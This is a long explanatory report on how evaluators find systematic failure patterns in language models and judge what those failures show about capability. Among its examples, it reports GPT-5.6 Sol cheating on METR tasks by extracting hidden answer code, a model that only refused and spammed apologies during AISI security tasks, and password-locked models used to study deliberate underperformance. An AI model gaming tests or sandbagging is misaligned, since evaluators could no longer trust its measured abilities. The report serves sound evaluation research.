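Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small failed over 85% of the new items. Because of the swap, always choosing the event named first would fail 50%, the same as guessing. These models were therefore choosing the earlier event. Some models had no trouble with the new items, but many others failed at least 25% of them, although the median error rate on the cleaned DROP benchmark was below 3%.

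The evaluator could strengthen this test with a minimal pair by also asking which event happened *first* in the same paragraphs. A model that always names the earlier event would get nearly all of those questions right, while a model that can't follow the paragraph would fail both versions.

The other pattern came from just two mistakes by the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one, a school needs to seat 4,422 students on six-seat buses. Claude correctly calculated that this takes exactly 737 buses, then said there can't be a fraction of a bus and rounded up to 738. In the other, it worked out that a puppy needs exactly five bags of food and rounded up to six.

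The researchers noticed that 5 is prime and that 737 is nearly prime, since its only factors besides 1 and itself are 11 and 67. They wrote three templates that each need a single division, and chose whole-number answers between 3 and 300 with different numbers of factors. They left out cases where Claude got the division itself wrong. Claude wrongly rounded up 20% of the time when the answer was prime, and less often as the answer's number of factors rose.

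This confirms the odd guess on new items, but the pattern is weaker than the one about events. Claude still got most of the prime cases right, and it is unclear why primes should matter. The 20% is an average over many questions, so it doesn't show whether Claude rounds up at random or always on the same questions.

All of these models date from January 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them. The figures are good evidence that the method finds real patterns, but they don't show whether current models still make these two mistakes.

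### Guesses borrowed from psychology

Evaluators can also get their guesses from outside the test. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) started with four well-known biases in human judgement and designed a test for each. Most of their experiments used Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code.

One of the biases is attribute substitution, where a person faced with a hard question answers an easier one instead. The researchers tested Codex for it by asking for simple functions with misleading names, such as a function that adds its inputs but is called "product_plus_2". Codex had solved all of these tasks without the misleading names. With the names in the instructions, it solved 4.4%, and in 80% of cases it wrote code that did what the name suggested.

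For each bias, Jones and Steinhardt required both a drop in accuracy and wrong answers of the form that the bias predicts. This guards against false alarms, because a strange prompt might lower accuracy for many reasons, but few of them would make the code match the name.

They then used the same bias to predict a dangerous mistake. They asked Codex to write code that deletes only the files that use *all* of the software packages on a list. Codex was right on 90% of prompts with one or two packages. With three or more, it wrote code that would delete the wrong files on at least 80% of prompts, often because the code would delete any file that used one of the packages.

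This approach finds only the mistakes that someone thinks to look for. An evaluator working from a list of human biases would probably not have looked for Claude's tendency to round up more often when the answer is prime.

### Grouping failures by computer

Evaluators can't practically read every mistake when there are thousands. In slice discovery, a program sorts a model's failures into groups, or "slices", that seem to have something in common. It usually converts each item into a list of numbers, with similar items getting similar numbers, and then looks for clusters. Evaluators can also sort the items into a tree of skills, with mathematics branching into arithmetic and then into division with remainders, and look for branches where a model does unusually badly.

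A program working alone may group items by something irrelevant, such as length. So Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, have a person answer a limited number of questions about whether items belong to a group. In their example, GPT-5 wrongly answered "Montreal" when asked whether London or Montreal is further north, perhaps because it treats cold places as northern. A program could then suggest a similar question, such as whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris goes north or south. GPT-5 wrongly answered "South", and a person would confirm that the two mistakes belong together.

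In one experiment, a program learned to recognise groups in a large collection of online comments. It requested answers about the comments it classified with the least confidence, because those answers improve it the most. For a group labelled "disagree", it reached 85.8% accuracy after 250 of the 12,504 available answers. Groups that share obvious words, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to recognise than groups defined by readers' reactions.

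This shows that a person can save a lot of labelling, but the experiment discovered no new groups, because people had already defined them all. The program only had to learn which comments belonged to them. In the example about northern cities, somebody still has to notice the first mistake and suspect a pattern. Accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing how common the group is. If four comments in five fall outside it, a program that always answers "outside" scores 80%.

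### How ProbeLLM searches for failures

Slice discovery needs a collection of failures to sort. ProbeLLM (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also writes the test questions. It starts with items from an existing benchmark, then repeatedly chooses whether to write a question on a topic it has not yet covered or vary one it has already asked, for example by changing a name or a number.

To decide where to look next, the program gives each earlier question a score:

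score = f/n + β × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of new questions the program has written in that question's branch of the search, f is how many of those the tested model failed, and N is the number of new questions written in the larger branch containing that one. The first term favours areas where the model often fails, the second favours areas the program has hardly explored, and β sets the balance between them.

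Suppose β is 1 and a branch of 12 questions splits into two. The model has failed six of the ten questions in the larger branch and one of the two in the smaller. The larger branch scores 0.6 + 0.50 = 1.10 and the smaller scores 0.5 + 1.11 = 1.61, so the program explores the smaller branch next, despite its lower failure rate.

In the main experiments, GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and judged whether the tested model's answers agreed with the reference answers. It could run Python code and search the web to work out and check those references. After 100 rounds for each of five starting benchmarks, ProbeLLM had a language model describe each mistake, then grouped the failures by both question and mistake. To describe a group, another prompt included typical failures from its centre, and failures from its edge alongside similar questions that the tested model had got right. Comparing the edge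 failures with those correct answers helps to show where the weakness ends.

The 12 models that Huang and colleagues tested failed between 31% and 90% of the questions, depending on the model and the starting benchmark. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because ProbeLLM deliberately looks for areas where a model fails. The number of failure groups is more useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures on the existing benchmarks formed two large groups, while ProbeLLM found 11 smaller ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number rose from four to 19.

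The number of groups found depends on the method, however. GPT-5.2 had five groups in one experiment and ten when Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 70B wrote the questions. For the five models for which the study gives this figure, between a third and a half of the failures fitted no group. The researchers also varied the grouping program's settings for four models. Failures that shared a group under at least one setting did so under 55% to 82% of settings on average, so some groups are much more stable than others.

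One group of questions that GPT-5.2 failed concerned hyperfine splitting, a topic in the spectroscopy of unpaired electrons. This weakness is worth knowing about, but it isn't brittle competence, because most people who could answer the other questions would fail these too.

### Checking ProbeLLM's answers

Five people with technical backgrounds checked samples of ProbeLLM's output. They agreed with all of GPT-5.2's judgements about whether an answer matched the reference, and they considered 93.6% of the reference answers correct. When shown five failures, four from one group and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The groups are therefore coherent, although a person might spot the odd one by its subject alone.

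An error rate of 6.4% in the reference answers matters more for strong models than for weak ones. GPT-5.2 failed 29% of the questions in one experiment. If 6.4% of all the questions in that experiment had wrong reference answers and the model answered those questions correctly, more than a fifth of its apparent failures would be label errors. For a model that fails 80% of the questions, the share would be at most 8%.

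### The danger of searching many groups

Even with a perfect answer key, an evaluator who searches through enough groups of test items will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a model has no weak spots, and the evaluator tests 200 groups, flagging any whose failure rate is high enough to occur by chance only 5% of the time. The evaluator will still flag about 10 groups (200 × 0.05).

These false patterns can look striking. If the model fails 10% of items at random and each group has 20 items, most groups will contain one to three failures, but about 4% will contain five or more, a failure rate of at least 25%. That is about nine groups out of 200. A person who reads the failures in one of those groups will probably find something the failures share, because items from the same topic have a lot in common.

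The cure is to write fresh items for the groups that look bad and test the model again:

| | True failure rate | Five or more failures in the first 20 items | Five or more again in 20 fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ordinary groups | 10% | about 9 groups | about 0.4 groups |
| One group with a real weakness | 50% | 99% chance | 99% chance |

On fresh items, the groups that stood out by chance return to about two failures each, while the group with a real weakness again fails often. The evaluator should report the failure rate on the fresh items, because the group was chosen for its high original rate, which is therefore likely to be too high. Retesting the same items would not be enough, since a model can fail them repeatedly without failing others of the same kind.

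A stricter threshold, like the correction that Długosz and colleagues applied to GSM-Symbolic, also reduces false alarms. But it requires the evaluator to know how many groups they have tried, and someone reading through mistakes may consider and drop dozens of ideas without counting them. Testing on fresh items works even without that count, provided the evaluator settles on the pattern before writing the items.

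The first-event pattern passes the test easily. Even if we treat only the 50 paragraphs as independent evidence, a model that guessed would fail 85% of them less than once in a million tries, so searching a few hundred patterns could not explain the result.

ProbeLLM's groups need the same check. The program does create fresh items when it varies a question that a model failed, and this often weeds out chance failures, but it forms its groups from failures only. Ten similar failures are strong evidence of a weakness if the model was asked 12 such questions, but weak evidence if it was asked 100. The program also writes many variations of the questions it explores, so failures tend to resemble each other wherever it has searched most.

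Huang and colleagues give a mathematical argument that the search will confirm a real weakness, but they count a single further failure among several variations as confirmation. That standard is too low because a model that fails 20% of all questions at random would fail at least one of ten variations 89% of the time.

### Cost, coverage and false alarms

| Method | Cost | What it can find | Main source of false alarms |
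|---|---|---|---|
| Reading every mistake (Vendrow and colleagues) | Hours of human reading, and experts for hard material | Patterns with at least one example in an existing test | A guess from one or two mistakes, until fresh items confirm it |
| Guesses from psychology (Jones and Steinhardt) | Low, since programs can check the code | Mistakes that resemble known human biases | Prompts that are hard for some other reason |
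| Active slice discovery (Zhang and colleagues) | A few hundred human judgements per group | More examples of a pattern that someone has begun to identify | Items that the program puts in the wrong group |
| ProbeLLM (Huang and colleagues) | Under $0.10 per question, so under $50 for 500 | New topics, if their questions have answers that can be checked | Wrong reference answers, and groups that reflect where it searched |

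ProbeLLM is the cheapest way to search widely for failures, but its price doesn't include the work of the people who must check its answers and test its groups on new items. Reading the failures is slow, but it showed that models had worked out the order of two events correctly before naming the wrong one, which a list of wrong answers would have hidden. A sensible division of labour is to have a program propose groups, have a person read the failures in the most promising ones, and then test the person's guess on new items.

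No method lets evaluators show that they have found every failure pattern. A model that makes no mistakes on 100 cleaned items could still fail up to about 3% of such items, because a model with a 3% failure rate has about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). All of those failures could have the same cause.

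## What does a strange failure show about what a model can do?

A model that fails in the same way on new items has a consistent failure pattern, but it may still have the skill being tested. If a person couldn't tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, we would doubt that they could do any arithmetic, because in people the two abilities go together. Language models often have one without the other, so a strange failure on one form of a task is weak evidence about how a model will do on other forms.

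Inferring a general skill from a high score is just as risky. A student who writes perfect olympiad proofs would rarely "prove" a false theorem, but GPT-5.4 regularly did both. A model can also score well because test items leaked into its training data, or because a default habit happens to give the right answer.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists distinguish performance, which is what someone actually does, from competence, which is roughly what they can do under favourable conditions. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* credits Noam Chomsky with introducing the distinction in the study of language. In the paper's extreme example, someone whose view is blocked can't read a page but hasn't lost the ability to read.

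Firestone applied the distinction to machines in 2020. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises his argument that people and machines often take a test under different conditions, so their scores may not reflect their underlying competence. The paper also cites Hu and Frank, who showed that incidental demands of a task can hide what a model can do. The small model phi-2 may be an example, since its drop in accuracy on the altered word problems disappeared when it could answer with a short program.

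Evaluators can't observe competence directly, so they infer it from performance under several conditions. They remove an obstacle that has nothing to do with the skill and check whether the failure goes away. What counts as an obstacle depends on the claim being tested. Evaluators can give a model a calculator to test whether it can solve word problems, but not to test whether it can multiply unaided. The best-known dispute about a strange failure is largely about what counts as an obstacle.

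### Apple's puzzles

The dispute began in June 2025 with an Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be enlarged step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

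The researchers took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. They allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens per answer. Every reasoning model they tested did well on small puzzles and got worse as the puzzles grew, until its accuracy dropped to almost zero.

Some details suggested that long answers weren't the only problem. The models began to write less reasoning close to the point of collapse, although most had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help with the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers, even though the model then only had to follow it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models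 may have seen few of them in training. They concluded that the models' reasoning does not generalise beyond a certain level of complexity.

### The objections

Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came mainly from the experiment's design. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.

One of the objections is plainly right. The Apple team counted models' answers as failures on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that when the boat holds k people and k is less than four, the puzzle is solvable only for up to 2k − 1 pairs, which is five when k is three. These failures were therefore label errors, but they don't explain why Claude failed with three pairs, because that puzzle has a solution.

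Lawsen also argues that long answers run into output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks needs 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks needs 82,000, which is over the limit. But the models began to fail at eight disks, where the list of moves needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that the models chose to stop early. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some of the failures, but it doesn't explain the wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues found partway through the solutions.

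Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of a list of moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials to measure the success rate reliably. This shows that the models could state the procedure, but it is weaker evidence that they could work it out, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that they could have memorised. It also doesn't contradict Apple's result, since a model can know a procedure and still be unable to follow it for 255 moves without a mistake.

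### What later tests settled

A model's success rate can collapse on larger puzzles even if the model is no worse at each move. Suppose it gets each move right 99.5% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. It will then solve the five-disk puzzle 86% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 28% of the time, and the ten-disk puzzle, with its 1,023 moves, less than 1% of the time. On a graph of success rate against number of disks, this constant error rate looks like a sudden drop.

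*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation. Models had to give the first part of a ten-disk solution, with the disks relabelled in a random order so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as the required number of moves grew, as in Apple's experiment, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. If this is right, the length of a task predicts failure, but the step at which the error occurs is random.

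A good fit doesn't rule out other causes, and one of Apple's results is hard to explain by a constant rate of slips. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. At a constant rate, the first mistake would come after the same number of moves on average in both puzzles, although chance alone makes that number vary a lot. *LEAD* (2026) uses a format that could help explain such cases. The model has to write down the position after each move as well as the move itself, so an evaluator can tell whether it chose the wrong move or lost track of the disks.

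*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that performance dropped sharply past a certain level of difficulty on most of its tasks. At intermediate levels, models often stated the rules correctly and then broke them. The paper cautions that these results show only that models' reasoning becomes unreliable on hard problems, not that they "stop reasoning".

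Newer models still have this weakness when they work without tools. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus each solved only 3 of 100 circuit problems at a depth of 127, and did no better than a trivial guess at a depth of 255. In one comparison, running code raised their accuracy on deep problems from 1% to 88%.

The collapse is therefore real, except on the River Crossing puzzles that had no solution, but it is better evidence that the models carry out steps unreliably than that they lack a method. Whether that counts as a failure to reason depends on whether "reasoning" includes carrying out hundreds of exact steps without tools. Many people would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves, so calling the models brittle would require comparing them with people under the same conditions.

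### Tests that reject correct answers

Faulty test problems like the impossible puzzles are common. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 software problems (27.6%), the ones that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

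That percentage applies only to the 138 problems, so it represents about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The other 362 problems may also contain faults. If no one could solve those 82 from the description alone, the highest score a model could earn fairly would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. One problem's tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked repairs to two others. A model that followed such a description exactly would fail every time, which looks like a systematic error.

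METR's software maintainers had found that the tests rarely rejected a valid patch. Both findings can be true, because a patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong.

The same faults can produce undeserved successes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not call for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were faulty too.

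### One model, two scores

The software that connects a model to a test can also create a pattern of failure. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how few actions a model needs compared with people. At first, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which seemed to show that it couldn't learn from experience.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a different explanation. When OpenAI's staff read Sol's attempts, they noticed that the test software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each turn, with only a record of its moves and some brief notes. On the public games, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when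 the software kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found an even larger gap with the next model. Its analysis, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, compares two setups. In the Standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by OpenAI to keep the model's hidden reasoning and summarise long histories.

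| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard setup. TNW adds that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard setup. Astra scored 62.7% in that setup.

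Astra's two scores measure different things, so neither is the "true" one. The Standard setup compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and a low score there is evidence that a model's notes leave out information it needs. The Provider Adapter setup measures what Astra can do with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores, with labels.

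### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even with a fixed setup, a score can depend on what counts as a success. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

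METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Cheating doesn't show whether a model could have solved the task honestly, so counting attempts that involve cheating as failures may understate its ability. Counting them as successes credits it with a different skill, finding holes in a test. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the general trend.

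### Separating a missing skill from weak elicitation

Elicitation means the prompts, tools, time and settings that evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, treats elicitation itself as a subject for experiments. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved results as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have.

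The first step is to read the transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examines 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which attempted 71 computer-security tasks ten times. In at least 30% of its attempts, one model did nothing but refuse, often by typing an apology into the tool for submitting answers. It used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether this model could solve the tasks it had refused. Other models gave up, declared the task impossible or asked the user for help.

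Evaluators can't closely read thousands of long transcripts, so they use programs to search them. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends reading a few transcripts first, then building a scanner for a specific sign, such as a refusal, and checking a sample of its results against human judgement. In the United States, CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes using similar tools to find and fix cheating.

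Once evaluators know how a model failed, they have to decide what to do about it. Guidance from METR (2024) sorts failures into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses | Fix it and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on practice tasks, then count any that remain as failures |
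| Tradeoff | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it in either of these ways |

METR suggests that a failure is spurious if an attentive person without special knowledge could spot and correct it, and if it tends to recur in the same direction. On this view, a strange but regular error is more likely to be superficial than a scattered one. METR describes its guidance as informed guesswork that it has not confirmed by experiment. The reversal curse, a regular error that larger models did not remove, is a reason to apply the rule cautiously. METR also requires that the same fix work on almost any task, which helps exclude such cases.

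Problems with formatting and tools are usually the easiest obstacles to remove. AISI told its models to use a tool on every turn, but three of them used one in less than three quarters of their messages, and AISI thinks clearer prompts might have helped.

More attempts can reveal an ability that a model shows only occasionally. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is fair for tasks like AISI's, where the model has to find a secret string that it could hardly guess. On a yes-or-no question, though, random guessing would be right at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. Extra time helps only if the model uses it, so METR suggests telling the model how much of its token budget is left and reminding it to check its answer.

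If none of this works, evaluators can train the model further on a small set of examples (fine-tuning). If a few examples greatly improve its performance on tasks of a different form, the model probably had most of the skill already. If it improves only on tasks like the examples, it may have learned a template, as seems to have happened when Llama 3.1 8B learned the Alice puzzle. METR therefore recommends developing fixes on one set of tasks and measuring the result on another.

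Deliberate underperformance can look like a patterned failure. Evaluators can test their methods on a "password-locked" model, which developers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the evaluators can't recover the ability without the password, they might miss hidden abilities in other models too.

All of these methods are better at showing that a model has a skill than that it lacks one. A model that passes a sound test without cheating can do the task under those conditions, but a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right conditions yet. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally to let a second team try to improve it.

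### What to report beside the score

A reader can't interpret a headline score without knowing the choices behind it. A capability report should therefore also state:

- the exact setup, including the tools, the reasoning effort, the token limit and what the model could remember between steps
- how many attempts the model had at each item, and whether one success was enough
- how the evaluators counted refusals, crashes and cheating, and what the score would be if they had counted them differently
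- how many items someone checked for faults, and how they chose those items
- which failure patterns remained, how often they occurred on fresh items, and what the evaluators did to remove them

METR goes further on the last point and asks for a written explanation of every test attempt that scored below the maximum. Evaluators should make as many of these choices as they can before seeing any results, so that they can't pick the most convenient figure afterwards. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for registering an evaluation in advance and reporting it.

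On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without tools and with up to 64,000 tokens, almost never produced a correct list of moves for eight or more disks, even when the prompt contained the procedure. In a small number of trials, the same model could write a program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks. A reader who wants a model to write software could reasonably conclude from these results that it is suitable, while one who wants it to follow a long checklist unaided could reasonably conclude that it is not.

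## Do these failures disappear as models improve?

Developers usually fix a failure once it becomes well known, but a model with every known failure fixed could still have many similar ones that nobody has found. Models could also make fewer mistakes each year while users remain unable to predict which answers need checking.

### What larger models had gained by 2024

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for a range of questions so easy that models never failed them. They compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and the open research project BLOOM. Some models had been trained only to predict text, while others had been trained further to follow instructions, often with human feedback.

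The researchers tested addition, anagrams, geography, science and everyday text tasks such as rearranging a conference timetable, with 15 wordings for each kind of question. They gave every question a difficulty score from 0 to 100, which estimates how often people would expect an average person to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores about 18, and a 16-letter anagram about 97.

All the models did worse on harder questions, so human expectations of difficulty were a useful guide on average. Larger models and those with further training got more answers right, but the gains came mostly on harder questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo at medium and high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy questions, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest difficulty. No model had an error-free range of difficulty. Only GPT-4 came close, and only in science, where it was almost perfect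 up to medium difficulty.

The further training also changed how models failed. Earlier models often gave no usable answer to a question they couldn't handle, while later ones gave a plausible wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' answers and found that people often accepted wrong ones. Checking worked well only for easy additions and for many of the anagrams, where anyone can verify the answer quickly.

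One weakness of the study is that its easiest questions were not always easy. All three geography questions that the paper prints have a difficulty above 91, so failing the easiest of them may not be strange. The study also left out reasoning models and models that use tools. It is good evidence that progress in those years did not remove errors on simple questions, but it can't show whether later progress has.

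### Puzzles that people can solve

Later progress has been much faster on puzzles chosen because people could solve them and models could not. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and that at least two of them solved it without training. A puzzle that only two out of ten people solved would still qualify, so a typical person might not solve every puzzle.

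In May 2025, leading models scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The best entry in that year's competition, which closed in November, scored 24.03% on private puzzles, according to ARC Prize (2025). On ARC Prize's list of results, GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026, GPT-6 95.0% in September and GPT-6.2 95.8% in November. The competition entries and commercial models ran under different conditions, but that can't explain most of the rise from 3% to over 95%.

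While models were still catching up with people on these puzzles, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of video games. People could solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

The leading models closed this gap too, within months, but many smaller or cheaper models have not:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
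|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Some of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores comes from the software around the models, but even in the Standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

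The smaller models show that success on one kind of puzzle doesn't guarantee success on another that people can also solve. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the grids and 2.6% on the games. Its training may have covered puzzles like the grids but not games like these, or the games may require exploration and memory that the grids do not. The scores alone don't show which explanation is correct.

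### Trick questions

Progress on trick questions has been slower. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, some worded to mislead. In 2024 its creator reported that leading models scored below 50% and that the questions were fully private, which SimpleBench describes as a protection against leakage into training data.

OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% on SimpleBench. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 76.4%, about 35 points higher. A year later the best score was 81.9%, by Claude Fable, a gain of less than six points.

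SimpleBench's results no longer show that people do better than the best model, although it still describes people as outperforming every model. The human score is 83.7%, only 1.8 points higher than the best model's. A score of 82% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about five points either way. The human score is even less certain because it comes from nine people, who answered only some of the questions, according to *SimpleBench*, a description by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks.

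They also don't show that the strange failures have disappeared. The best model's remaining errors are ordinary if it misses the same questions that people miss, but not if it misses questions that nearly everyone gets right, and the average would be the same in both cases. Outsiders can't check which questions it misses, or look for label errors, because the questions are private. Some of the slowdown could come from faulty questions that no model can get right.

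### Agents have become more accurate than reliable

An agent that completes a task once may fail when someone runs it again or rewords the instructions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured this kind of reliability separately from accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years up to mid-2026.

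The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves airline customers, for example by changing bookings and issuing refunds. Because 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors, they used only the other 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also tested it with five rewordings of each task, faults in its tools, and changes to details such as date formats. They combined the results into twelve measures of four qualities: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether its confidence matches its success, and how much harm its mistakes could do. The overall reliability score averages the measures of the first three qualities. It leaves out harm because a good average could hide rare but severe failures.

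For each task, they calculated how consistent the outcome was from the agent's success rate p:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 for consistency if it succeeds in all five attempts, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. It also scores 1 if it fails all five, so a model whose errors are all systematic would score 1. The researchers designed the score to measure reliability independently of accuracy, so better consistency doesn't necessarily mean fewer systematic errors.

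Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public table of results, shows the effect:

| | Most reliable agent | Most accurate agent | Least accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 80.0% | 16.7% |
| Overall reliability | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
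| Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The least accurate agent was almost as consistent as the other two because it nearly always failed.

Robustness to rewording measures brittle competence more closely. It is an agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The seven most accurate agents in Princeton's table averaged 0.87 and the other eight averaged 0.85, so the more accurate agents were barely less sensitive to wording. The measure may also understate the problem, because an agent that fails different tasks after the rewording can still score 1 if it fails the same number.

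Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only a little over the two years, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between attempts.

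In the airline tasks, the newest models broke the rules much less often, but the most common violation for every model was still charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The overall improvement looks larger when measured by distance from a perfect score. Even the least reliable agent scored 0.69 for reliability, partly because consistent failure earns credit and most agents coped well with faulty tools. The most reliable agent scored 0.87, so it was 0.13 from a perfect score, less than half the least reliable agent's distance of 0.31. This compares agents, not years, but it shows why a gain of 0.18 isn't negligible.

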